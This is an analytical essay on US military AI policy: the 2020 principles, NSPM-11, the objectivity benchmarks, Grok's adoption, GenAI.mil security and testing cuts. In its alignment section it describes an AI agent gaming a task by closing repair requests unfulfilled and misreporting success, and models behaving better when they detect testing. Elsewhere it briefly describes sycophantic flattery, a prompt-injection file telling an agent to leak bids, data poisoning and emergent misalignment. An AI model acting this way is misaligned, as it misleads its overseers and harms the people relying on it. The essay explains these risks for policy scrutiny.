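The **Reliable** principle prevents people from trusting a system in conditions it hasn't been tested in. The new definition keeps more of this principle than of the other three, because a model that is "factually accurate" and "mission relevant" must at least do its job. But it drops the duty to write down the intended uses and keep testing within them for the life of the system. The board admitted that this could be very hard, because some predictive systems have no known right answer to check against, and several AI systems working together can have too many possible states to test. It therefore wanted the effort to depend on the stakes, with little or no assurance where no one's life, well-being or property is at risk. A tool for summarizing budget documents could pass quickly, which weakens the complaint that the principles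 slow everything down.

The **governable** principle addresses failures that nobody can stop. The board worried about AI systems that react to an enemy's AI systems faster than leaders can find a way to de-escalate. For instance, two automated cyber defenses could respond to each other for several minutes before anyone understood what was happening. Even if each move were lawful and based on accurate information, the exchange could widen a conflict that neither side wanted. The board compared the remedy to the circuit breakers that halt trading when share prices reach a set threshold. Military versions could include caps on the force a system may use, or extra authorizations for certain operations. The board did not insist on a complete off switch in every case, because the military already has non-AI systems that nobody can call back after a certain point.

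**Responsible**, in its old sense, referred to people. The board described three layers of responsibility: the officials who design, buy and test a system, the commanders and operators who use it in combat, and the investigations and state liability that follow a violation. It also said commanders can answer for a decision only if they know enough about how the system behaves, so this principle depends on traceability. Military justice and the law of armed conflict still cover much of the second and third layers, so the loss there is limited. The loss is probably greater in the first layer, where an official can approve a poor dataset without breaking any law, years before anyone uses the system.

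### What NSPM-11 restored

President Trump reintroduced part of this in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on 5 June, five months after Hegseth's speech. It applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. It replaced President Biden's memorandum of October 2024, known as NSM-25, whose aims included safe AI development and international AI governance, according to AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*. The administration complained in the White House's *Fact Sheet* that the Biden document had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates" and left the military dependent on single vendors.

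Trump wrote that NSPM-11 "hereby rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The associated guidance probably doesn't include the 2020 principles, because they predate NSM-25 by more than four years.

The policy has four pillars:

- Adoption: agencies must speed up their use of AI, remove "unnecessary barriers" and give their staff broad access to the most advanced models.
- Adaptation: they should adapt commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers, and customize or build their own where security or the mission rules out a commercial product.
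- Assurance: systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and must undergo rigorous testing. Agencies must also make sure that no company can disable a system the military depends on.
- Accountability: agencies must not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance, and commanders and agency heads answer for this.

The assurance pillar is the closest to the 2020 principles, but unlike them, it includes definitions. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, had described setting standard definitions as a foundational task in putting the principles into practice.

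| Term in NSPM-11 | Definition | Closest 2020 wording | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The ability to "perform as required, without failure, under given conditions" | Reliable: explicit, well-defined uses, with testing across the whole life cycle | No duty to define the uses explicitly |
| Robustness | The ability to keep up a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions" | None; "reliable" covers only the defined uses | Goes further than the 2020 text |
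| Steerability | The ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" toward given objectives | Governable: systems fulfill their intended functions | Concerns how a model behaves internally as well as what it does |
| Controllability | The ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed" | Governable: people can disengage or deactivate a system | No explicit mention of switching it off |

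The board's 2019 draft called for testing the "safety, security, and robustness" of AI systems, but the department changed "robustness" to "effectiveness" when it adopted the principles. Trump therefore restored a robustness requirement that the Pentagon had removed in his first term. It helps with the launcher detector, because a tester who has to consider varied circumstances has a reason to try unfamiliar trucks and snow. This brings back some of the statistical half of "equitable". But the definition of robustness requires only "a level of performance", without a number, so a manager could still offer the 3.8 percent average.

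Steerability suits general-purpose language models better than anything in the 2020 text because it does not depend on a list of defined uses. Its definition does not specify whose objectives the model should pursue. A model that is easy to steer toward military goals may be just as easy to steer toward a political slant, which the accountability pillar forbids.

Much less of the "traceable" principle returned. Trump ordered a training curriculum to teach staff the capabilities and limits of AI, which resembles the old requirement that relevant personnel understand the technology. But NSPM-11 has no general requirement for auditable methods, data sources or design documents. An agency might still need such records to pass the required tests, depending on how strict they are.

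The accountability pillar is narrower than the old principle of responsibility. In 2020, the department made its personnel responsible for developing, deploying and using AI. Under NSPM-11, commanders and agency heads are accountable for "these obligations", meaning the rules on speech, ideological bias, surveillance, civil liberties and privacy in the same paragraph. An official who bought a detector with a 20 percent error rate on local trucks would not obviously have broken any of those rules. The Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive, which Trump ordered Hegseth to update, covers human judgment over the use of force.

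NSPM-11 is a presidential order, so it outranks Hegseth's memorandum, and it instructs him to bring the Pentagon's policies into line with it. This matters most for testing, which Hegseth had listed among the areas with "blockers" to eliminate and Trump now wanted to be "rigorous". An official can cite the assurance pillar to defend a slow test, while a colleague who wants to skip it can cite the adoption pillar and call the test an unnecessary barrier. Trump gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies until 3 October 2026 to submit standard testing methods, which could settle some of these disputes.

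Observers disagreed about how much had changed. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) described the emphasis on testing as a departure from the administration's earlier guidance. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center when the Pentagon adopted the 2020 principles, compared NSPM-11 with the Biden memorandum and told Breaking Defense that he did not see "a dramatic break". He said NSPM-11 emphasized the right things about testing, steerability and controllability. Both views can be right, since NSPM-11 can be stricter than Hegseth's memorandum and still resemble Biden's.

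Others doubted that the promises would do much. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) was more favorable, calling the limits on censorship, ideological bias and surveillance among the clearest civil liberties commitments in any US policy on AI. But it pointed out that Trump had created no dedicated oversight or reporting to enforce them. NSPM-11 requires an agency head who keeps a supplier that has repeatedly violated the policy to report the exception to the White House within 30 days, but sets no such duty for a commander who breaks the ban on unlawful surveillance.

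## Objective truthfulness as a requirement for AI models

Hegseth's definition begins with "objectively truthful AI capabilities". He ordered a benchmark to test models for this quality, but he did not define it in the memorandum or the speech. The most natural reading is that a model's answers should follow the evidence, whatever its developer or user would like to be true. Several different properties could fall under that description, and a model can have some of them without the others. Suppose a planner asks a language model about a bridge on the route of a tank column:

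| Property | What it requires | How a model could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Its statements match the facts | It describes the bridge as intact because its data predate the flood that destroyed it |
| Honesty | It does not assert what its own information contradicts | It assures an eager planner that the bridge will hold the tanks, but gives the correct, lower weight limit to anyone who asks neutrally |
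| Calibration | Its stated confidence matches how often it is right | A third of the bridges it calls "90% likely to hold" collapse |
| Political neutrality | It treats comparable requests from rival political camps alike | It writes a rousing speech for a bill to fund the bridge and a feeble one against it |
| Willingness to answer | It attempts the question | It declines to discuss military operations |

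A model with old data can be honest but wrong, and a model that declines a request has stated nothing false. Hegseth wanted models to be "factually accurate", banned ideological tuning, and ruled out models that won't help fight wars. He did not mention honesty or calibration, though planners depend on both.

### The 2025 order on "woke AI"

Much of Hegseth's vocabulary comes from Executive Order 14319, which Trump signed on 23 July 2025. The order requires agencies to buy only large language models built according to two "Unbiased AI Principles" (Executive Office of the President, *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government*, 2025).

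The first principle, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Hegseth left out the last requirement, a loose demand for calibration, six months later. The second principle, ideological neutrality, bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A slant is therefore acceptable if the developer discloses it, for instance by publishing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question.

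Trump gave three examples of the problem. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in its images. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. A third generated text saying that nobody should "misgender" another person even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Only the first is a plain factual error. The second is unequal treatment, and the third is a moral judgment, which facts cannot verify.

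The order's definition of DEI includes the suppression of facts about race or sex, which any standard of truth would forbid, but also the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, which researchers study and debate with evidence. A model that accurately summarized research supporting one of these concepts would satisfy the order's first principle but might violate its second. The Brennan Center predicted that the order would make AI less reliable and promote censorship. A defender of the order could reply that it targets only deliberate manipulation, so an accurate summary would be allowed, but that depends on how a contracting officer interprets the order.

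Russell Vought, the White House budget director, issued the guidance on 11 December 2025, three weeks late. In restating the neutrality principle, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, dropped the words "such as DEI", which makes it read as a ban on every kind of dogma. Agencies must ask each vendor for four things:

- the acceptable use policy
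- a model, system or data card, which summarizes how the developer trained and tested the model
- tutorials or guides for users
- a way for users to report biased answers

An agency that wants more assurance can also ask the vendor to disclose system prompts, descriptions of content filters, changes made to satisfy foreign regulators, and the results of its own bias tests. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

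Vought set no passing score and required no agency to test a model itself. Hickok (2026) criticized him for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Four civil society groups objected to the principles themselves. When the General Services Administration drafted contract terms based on them, the groups asked it to remove the "ill-defined" requirements, according to EPIC (2026), one of the four. Both complaints are fair, and they are connected because nobody can audit a vendor strictly against an undefined standard.

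### Whether the rules reach military systems

Trump told the budget office to make exceptions for national security systems "as appropriate". Vought exempted all of them but encouraged agencies to apply the guidance to them where practicable. Federal law defines these systems as those used for intelligence, command of forces, weapons or other direct military missions, along with classified systems, but excludes those used for routine administration such as payroll. The guidance therefore covers a chatbot that helps Pentagon staff with travel forms but not one that helps choose targets.

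For national security systems, Vought referred agencies to other policies, including the Pentagon's 2022 Responsible AI pathway. Four weeks later, Hegseth banned ideological tuning. Neither his ban nor the ban on ideological bias in NSPM-11 exempts weapons or intelligence. The military systems that Vought left out are now subject to a similar rule, but without his list of documents to support it.

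The Pentagon was slow to carry out the part that did bind it. Vought gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their buying policies, and the Department of Energy (2026) issued its version in May. The Pentagon's contracting chief, John Tenaglia, sent out templates on 20 October (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Tenaglia called compliance with the White House principles mandatory but let each part of the department adapt the language to the risk of a purchase. Contracting offices can use the templates to decide which documents to request, tell bidders what to submit, and write the requirement into the contract.

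### The benchmarks due in April 2026

A benchmark is a set of test questions and a scoring rule that let people compare models on the same task. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* calls benchmarks the standard way to find out whether AI works, and argues that the Pentagon still struggles to answer that question.

As of early December 2026, almost eight months after the CDAO's deadline of 9 April, no objectivity benchmark is public, so it is unknown whether the CDAO finished one, what it would contain, what score a model would need, or whether it has influenced any purchase. The office may have a good reason for secrecy, because developers can train their models on published questions, which inflates their scores. It may also have missed the deadline. Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called 90 days "unrealistic for such a fundamentally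 difficult challenge" in *Tech leader*.

The October templates are weak evidence for the second explanation. Harper describes vendors' documents in some detail and doesn't mention an objectivity benchmark, though a finished one would have been an obvious thing to include. That month, GAO still described objectivity as a primary procurement criterion under the January strategy.

A separate project, MYSTIC DEPOT, may eventually supply the tools. In March, the Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for an "evaluation harness", software that runs any model through the same tests, along with benchmarks specific to government work. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’* (2026), the harness should work on classified networks and resist attempts to game the scores. Officials did not present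 the project as the way to carry out Hegseth's order. Companies had until 24 March to respond, 16 days before the CDAO's deadline.

On 13 November the CDAO, the office responsible, became the Super Intelligence Office and moved its public material to a new website, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that experts urged the renamed office to publish as much as the CDAO once did.

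### How researchers measure bias and truthfulness

Researchers outside the Pentagon have developed several tests that such a benchmark could borrow from. For one of them, *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) put 30 political questions to 24 models and had about 10,000 Americans judge the answers. On 18 of the questions, both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Respondents rated OpenAI's models the most slanted and Google's among the least. This is decent evidence that the administration did not invent the problem. But the study measured perceptions, and a true answer can look slanted to someone who dislikes it.

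Another approach, which Vought mentions as an option, is to ask a model to argue for a policy and then, in a matching prompt, to argue against it. Anthropic did this with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), and had one of its own models grade whether the two answers were equally helpful. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97 percent of pairs, xAI's Grok 4 in 96 percent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 in 95 percent, OpenAI's GPT-5 in 89 percent and Meta's Llama 4 in 66 percent. Anthropic competes with the other four companies, so the ranking deserves some caution, though it did not put its own model first. The method also doesn't measure truthfulness, since a model that wrote equally good essays for and against a flat earth would get full marks.

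Tests of truthfulness ask questions with known answers, and the result depends heavily on how testers treat "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argued that most benchmarks encourage guessing because a wrong answer costs no more than an admission of ignorance. OpenAI illustrated this with two of its models on a set of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
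|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

A buyer who looked only at the share of right answers would choose o4-mini, which gave almost three times as many false answers as the other model. Hegseth's phrase "factually accurate" doesn't establish which model is better, and his impatience with models that refuse requests could push a buyer toward o4-mini, the worse of the two.

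Google, xAI and OpenAI now supply models to GenAI.mil, but these studies tested public versions from 2025 on civilian questions. They are therefore weak evidence of how the military versions handle an intelligence report.

### One hundred contacts

Calibration is easier to measure than neutrality and probably matters more in combat. Suppose a model rates each of 100 radar contacts as "80% likely hostile". If the model were well calibrated, about 80 of them would be hostile. If only 60 are, the model is overconfident.

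A commander who engages any contact rated at least 75 percent likely to be hostile would fire on all 100, expecting to hit about 20 that posed no threat, when the real number is 40. If the model had given the correct figure of 60 percent, the commander would not have fired on any of them under the same rule.

Bad luck is an unlikely explanation. If the true rate were 80 percent and the contacts were independent of one another, the chance that 60 or fewer would be hostile is less than one in 100,000. But with only ten contacts, six or fewer would be hostile about 12 percent of the time. A unit could use an overconfident model for weeks before it had enough cases to notice the problem, and it would notice only if it found out what each contact really was.

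Statisticians often grade forecasts with the Brier score, where lower is better. They square the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if hostile, 0 if not) for each contact, then average the results.

| What the model says | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% for all 100 contacts | (60 × 0.2² + 40 × 0.8²) / 100 | 0.28 |
| 50% for all 100 | (60 × 0.5² + 40 × 0.5²) / 100 | 0.25 |
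| 60% for all 100 | (60 × 0.4² + 40 × 0.6²) / 100 | 0.24 |
| 90% for 60 contacts, of which 54 are hostile, and 15% for the other 40, of which 6 are | (54 × 0.1² + 6 × 0.9² + 6 × 0.85² + 34 × 0.15²) / 100 | 0.105 |

The overconfident model scores worse than one that answers 50 percent every time. The model that always answers 60 percent is perfectly calibrated but not much use, because it gives every contact the same probability. The last model is calibrated and also separates most of the hostile contacts from the rest. A developer could remove all ideology from the overconfident model without improving its score.

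### Four hard cases

Some questions for an objectivity benchmark would be easy to write because their answers are settled facts, such as the race of the Founding Fathers and the winner of the 2020 presidential election. Trump has long disputed the election result, but a model that presented both sides as equally well supported would mislead the user while seeming neutral. If truthfulness and neutrality conflict over a settled fact, truthfulness has to come first, or the standard is only about politics. Including questions whose answers embarrass both parties would help show that the CDAO was serious about objectivity.

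Estimates of an adversary's intentions are harder. If an army is massing on a border, nobody can look up whether it will attack within 30 days, and its own leaders may not have decided. Dalton asked what objectivity would mean in such a case. The best available answer is that an objective estimate is one reached by a sound method. Intelligence Community Directive 203, the standard for American intelligence analysts, requires them to be objective and independent of political considerations, and to separate evidence from assumptions. It also assigns probability ranges to words, so that "likely" means 55 to 80 percent. The CDAO could hold models to the same rules. It could also grade their forecasts as in the radar contacts example, although invasions are rare and past ones may be in a model's training data.

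A targeting recommendation mixes fact and judgment. "Strike the launcher now" could rest on a finding that the vehicle is a launcher, a forecast that it will fire within the hour, an estimate that a dozen civilians are nearby, and a view that destroying it is worth the danger to them. Testers can check the first three against what happened. The fourth is a moral and legal judgment that the law leaves to the commander. A developer who tunes the model to give civilian lives more or less weight is making a value choice. A model that presented the four parts separately would be more truthful than one that offered a single confident recommendation, and the commander could see which part to question.

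Hegseth's standard should also protect unwelcome answers, such as an estimate that a staff's planned offensive has a 30 percent chance of success, and this may be its most valuable use. But in the same memorandum, the Department of War tells the CDAO to measure how much people use each AI system and how it affects missions, and to base future funding mainly on those figures. This works against the standard because people tend to prefer agreeable software, so a model that tells colonels what they want to hear could have high usage. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the model had begun to flatter users, and it later named extra training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a likely cause.

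### Does ideological tuning endanger soldiers?

Trump and Hegseth presented biased AI as a practical danger as well as a political irritation. Spelled out, their argument has four premises:

1. Soldiers and planners will act on what language models tell them.
2. Some developers tune their models ideologically, and this makes some answers false or misleading.
3. Some of those answers concern things that matter in combat.
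4. Buying only models without such tuning will reduce the danger.

The first premise is increasingly safe to assume. The military version of ChatGPT is mainly for unclassified planning, policy, logistics and administration, where mistakes are rarely fatal. But one of Hegseth's showcase projects is developing AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

Trump's examples and the survey by Westwood and colleagues partly support the second premise. Critics can object that odd pictures of Vikings don't show that a model will misread a battlefield. The best reply is that tuning a model on one subject can change its behavior on unrelated ones. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. On selected questions that had nothing to do with code, the model then gave harmful answers about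 20 percent of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The paper did not study DEI, so it makes spillover from political tuning plausible but doesn't demonstrate it. The same concern applies equally to tuning a model to be anti-woke.

The third premise has the least evidence. Trump's examples are all civilian, and Hegseth's memorandum gives none. A plausible military example is a patrol leader asking how villagers would react if male soldiers searched women at a checkpoint. A model trained to avoid generalizing about sex and religion might give a vague answer that gets someone hurt. The armed forces might keep a real case secret, and waiting for casualties would be a poor way to set a standard. The lack of examples is therefore a reason to test models on such questions before concluding that the problem is common.

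Every commercial chatbot is tuned, so "without such tuning" in the fourth premise must mean "tuned in an acceptable way". Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon itself has begun to field "military-tuned" models. Dalton agreed that the military needs accurate outputs but objected that the objectivity requirement "conflates legitimate technical needs with political positioning". DEI is the only ideology Hegseth named along with the ban. But a model that habitually overrated American weapons or underrated a despised enemy could also get soldiers killed, and a buyer who looked only for DEI would miss that bias. Hegseth's supporters can answer that "ideological tuning" is a general phrase and that the CDAO is free to test for slant in every direction.

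That would be a good reading of the order. The argument justifies searching for distortion in the subjects soldiers ask about, whoever caused it, and the search would have to include the department's own tuning. But the argument gives no reason to treat one side's ideology as the main source of error.

### The dispute over Grok

Grok was the first visible test of how seriously the Pentagon took the standard. Musk had pitched Grok as an alternative to chatbots he considered too woke, and Hegseth announced its adoption in the speech in which he promised that the Pentagon's AI "will not be woke" (Michigan Public, *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry*, 2026). Critics thought Hegseth was replacing one slant with another.

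They had strong evidence in Grok, which posted antisemitic comments and praise for Hitler on Musk's social network, X, in July 2025. xAI apologized and blamed a faulty update that had been live for 16 hours. The update had restored old instructions, including an instruction not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. This is about as clear a case of harmful ideological tuning as any of Trump's three, whether or not xAI intended the result.

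The studies of political bias are inconclusive. Grok 4 did very well on Anthropic's paired prompts, but respondents in the survey by Westwood and colleagues rated xAI's models the second most left-leaning, after OpenAI's. That rating fits neither Musk's marketing nor the view of critics who consider Grok simply right-wing. Both studies average over many ordinary questions, so neither would reveal much about a rare and extreme failure.

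*Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Grok, which Hegseth had promised for January 2026, reached GenAI.mil on 31 August, together with ChatGPT. An unnamed official told Vincent that a "diverse suite" of models would give troops the tools they need and keep the department from depending on one supplier. This is a reasonable argument for buying Grok as one model among several, since a user who doubts its answer can ask Gemini the same question, but it doesn't show that Grok is truthful. Both new models had passed Impact Level 5, a security standard for protecting sensitive unclassified data, which doesn't measure whether a model's answers are right.

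The Pentagon has published no test of Grok's objectivity. A single test before purchase would not have been enough, because Grok's July 2025 failure came from an update to a model already in use. To catch similar failures, testers would have to repeat their tests after every change, and Hegseth wants soldiers to have new models within 30 days of their public release.

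## Secure employment of AI models and the pressure for speed

"Securely" is the least explained word in Hegseth's definition of responsible AI. The nearest thing to an official gloss came five months later in NSPM-11, where the White House defined "AI security" as protecting the "confidentiality, integrity, and availability" of AI technology from design through deployment. These are the three traditional aims of computer security. Testing how a system behaves is a separate requirement in the same document, but it also belongs in any sensible reading of the word. The Army's launcher detector could fail in each of these four ways while passing on the other three:

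| Sense of "secure" | What it requires | How the launcher detector could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy of data | Only authorized people see what goes in and comes out | An enemy reads the analysts' queries and learns which valleys the drones are watching |
| Integrity of the model | Nobody alters the model or its training data without permission | A saboteur adds doctored images, so the software ignores any launcher with a certain stripe on its roof |
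| Availability | The system works when a unit needs it | Jamming cuts the link to the server during an attack |
| Tested behavior | Testers know how the system performs where people will use it | It flags fuel trucks in snow, where nobody tried it |

The Pentagon has decades of experience with the first three because they apply to every computer it owns, but it has much less experience with the behavior of language models.

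### How a model gets onto GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil opened on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini for Government as its first model. The same day, Hegseth told all personnel to "log in, learn" the platform and work it into their daily routines immediately (Arroyo, 2025, *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*).

Before a model reaches a Pentagon network, officials determine how sensitive the data it will handle is. GenAI.mil handles controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, such as personnel files. The Pentagon grades cloud services by Impact Level. Level 5 covers this kind of material, and Level 6 covers material classified as Secret. The supplier then has to show that its data centers and software meet many security requirements, such as those for encryption and login access. FedRAMP, a government-wide program, checks many of these, and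 the Pentagon adds requirements of its own. A senior official then weighs the remaining risks and signs an authorization to operate. Under a practice called reciprocity, other offices can accept that authorization instead of repeating the work.

Google's cloud held both FedRAMP High, the program's strictest level, and Impact Level 5 when the site opened, according to Google Cloud (2025). The CDAO said the Level 5 certification made the tools "secure for operational use".

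That is a fair claim about the secrecy of data, but it is little evidence of how a model will behave. Suppose a clerk asks an AI agent to summarize a supplier's bid, and the file contains hidden text that instructs the agent to email the competing bids to an outside address. A poorly defended agent might obey, even if every server worked as certified. The risk grew in March 2026, when Google gave GenAI.mil users a tool for building their own agents for unclassified work (Kelly, 2026, *Gemini for Government*). Offices can now create agents whose behavior officials did not examine when they authorized the platform.

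Each component also needs its own authorization. Google Cloud's *Deployment guidance for Gemini for Government* describes connectors, which let the model search data held in other companies' products. It lists some of them as covered by FedRAMP High, with Level 5 authorization still pending. A Pentagon office could therefore have an authorized model but no authorized way to connect it to the office's files.

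### What fits into 30 days

In the January 2026 memorandum, Hegseth told the CDAO to agree on a delivery schedule with vendors that would meet his 30-day target for new models. He listed testing and authorizations to operate among the blockers to eliminate, and told officials to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war". He also required any office that refuses a CDAO request for data to justify the refusal within seven days.

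There is a security argument for the 30-day rule as well as a military one. Attackers share tricks for manipulating models, so a model can become easier to fool the longer it stays in service. Hegseth wrote that new models were becoming "smarter and more robust every day".

Whether 30 days is realistic depends on what the Pentagon is adding. A new version of Gemini on servers that already have authorization should need less paperwork than a model from a new supplier such as xAI, whose Grok took more than seven months to reach GenAI.mil.

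The rule leaves time for some useful testing. To be 95 percent confident that a model fails in fewer than one use in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials with no failures, on questions that resemble real use. Software can run and grade 3,000 simple questions in hours. If experts have to judge the answers, a team of five needs six days, assuming each expert judges 100 a day. But one failure in 1,000 is a weak guarantee on a platform this large, because it would mean 3,000 failures a day if each of the three million people with access asked one question daily. A field exercise with troops would be hard to plan, run and analyze within the month.

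### What "imperfect alignment" means

Hegseth accepted the risks of "imperfect alignment" for speed, but he did not define alignment. In the technical sense, a model is aligned when it pursues what its developers and users intend, and even a very capable model can be badly aligned. For example, if a supply officer tells an agent to clear a backlog of 400 overdue truck repair requests, the agent could close all 400 without arranging any repairs and report that the backlog is gone. It can operate the repair system, but it hasn't pursued what the officer wanted, which was to get the trucks working. Alignment failures can also be hard to catch, because some models behave better when they detect that they are being tested.

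No current model is perfectly aligned, so a military that required perfect alignment would never use one. Hegseth's sentence is right in that sense. The important questions are how much misalignment the Pentagon accepts, for which uses, and whether anyone measures it first.

He may also have used "imperfect alignment" to mean moving before every office has signed off. Elsewhere in the Department of War memorandum, "aligned" and "aligns" describe policies that agree with one another. The technical meaning seems more likely in a strategy about AI models, but one sentence is not enough to be sure. Trump did not use the term in NSPM-11, where the closest equivalent is "steerability".

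### Is delay the greater risk?

On the technical reading, the argument for speed has four premises:

1. Rivals are fielding military AI quickly, so American forces lose ground when they wait.
2. A new model usually does the job better than the one it replaces.
3. Testing and authorization cause much of the delay.
4. The mistakes of a hastily fielded model will do less harm, or be easier to repair, than the losses from waiting.

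The first premise is plausible, although Hegseth wrote in the same memorandum that the United States has a lead to "build on". A country that is ahead risks less by taking a few weeks to test, unless its lead is very short.

The second is true on average, but there are important exceptions. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update, and xAI's faulty Grok update was live for 16 hours. The public noticed both problems quickly, so a military customer that waited a couple of weeks before updating would have avoided them, even if nobody in the Pentagon had run a test.

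The third premise has the least support. Hegseth gave no figures on how long testing takes or how much time the department would save without it, and Plumb and Horowitz blamed other causes. There is some evidence that Pentagon testing is badly organized. In December 2025, GAO auditors found that the Pentagon's test policies "do not consistently reflect leading practices", such as involving testers early, according to a letter to Hegseth published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). But the auditors' remedy for slow testing was to start it sooner, not to treat it as a blocker.

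The fourth premise depends on what the model is for. Here is an invented comparison of two tools, each facing a 20-day test that has a 5 percent chance of catching a serious fault:

| | Drafting tool | Targeting tool |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the new model | 500 staff hours a day | One fewer mistaken death every 40 days |
| Cost of waiting 20 days | 10,000 hours | 0.5 deaths |
| Harm from a serious fault | 40,000 hours | 30 deaths |
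| Expected benefit of the test | 2,000 hours | 1.5 deaths avoided |
| Better choice | Field it now | Test it first |

The drafting tool's test would be worthwhile only if it had more than a 25 percent chance of catching a serious fault. For the targeting tool, the threshold is about 1.7 percent. But if fighting were so heavy that the new targeting model would prevent a death every day, waiting 20 days would lead to 20 more deaths, and Hegseth's rule would be right for that tool too. His instruction to weigh risks "as if we were at war" amounts to using the wartime figure all the time.

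Hegseth's best reply is that the military can learn in the field. He wanted "feedback within days not years" and updates that arrive faster than an enemy can adapt. Learning in the field works for faults that users can see, such as an agent that crashes, but it works badly for an overconfident estimate or a false intelligence summary, because users may act on it without ever discovering the error.

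The argument is fairly strong for office work and weak for targeting outside a major war. It also depends on the probability of a serious fault, which officials can estimate only by testing. The Pentagon could avoid much of the conflict between speed and testing by using a new model for drafting in the first week and keeping the old one in targeting until testers have finished. The memorandum does not make this distinction, and Hegseth wanted rapid model updates "across all echelons".

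### Fewer people to oversee testing

The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is the Pentagon's independent check on weapons testing. Congress created it in 1983 after scandals over inadequate testing, including rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam. The office oversees operational tests, in which troops use a weapon in realistic conditions, and live fire tests, which examine how well a weapon survives attack or destroys its targets. The director reports to both the secretary and Congress, so a program manager who wants a weapon to pass cannot overrule the office's findings.

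On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel, DefenseScoop reported. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) also required contractor support to end within seven days. Hegseth argued that the office did redundant work that no law required and slowed the delivery of weapons, and he expected to save $300 million a year.

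Counts of the earlier staff differ. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 civilian positions, of which 106 were filled. A table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89. Both report a drop to 30, and the GAO table shows a recovery to 45 by January 2026. The cyber assessment program, probably the closest to AI software, fell from ten positions to five, then rose to nine. The land warfare team fell from 19 to four, then rose only to five.

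The number of weapon programs on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some programs had been cancelled or merged, so the cuts do not explain the whole drop. But the remaining officers told GAO that they each had more programs, or had programs in unfamiliar fields, and that weapons with undocumented shortfalls were now more likely to reach troops. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped.

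These cuts affect AI inside weapons much more directly than chatbots, because the list consists of weapon programs. The most relevant gap is in a fast-track procurement route called the middle tier of acquisition. As of February 2026, the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 efforts on that route, and its staff worried that the military services could use it to avoid testing. An AI-guided weapon that the Army wanted quickly would be a natural candidate for this route.

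In April 2026, the Pentagon asked Congress for another large cut, according to the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026):

| | 2025 spending | 2026 budget | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing office | $348.7 million | $336.1 million | $112.4 million |
| Live fire testing, within that total | $109.6 million | $108.1 million | $11.0 million |
| Central investment in test and evaluation, a separate program | $803.8 million | $807.5 million | $1,153.8 million |

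The request would cut the testing office by two thirds while raising central investment in testing by 43 percent. The Pentagon would still invest in better ways to test weapons, but fewer independent evaluators would judge the results. The same request would raise funding for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, although nearly all of the increase is mandatory spending, which Congress handles outside the annual appropriations bills.

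In the 2026 defense act, Congress required the secretary to request enough money for the testing office to do its job. The office was still analyzing its workload in June 2026, so the Pentagon decided how much to request before it knew how many people the office needed.

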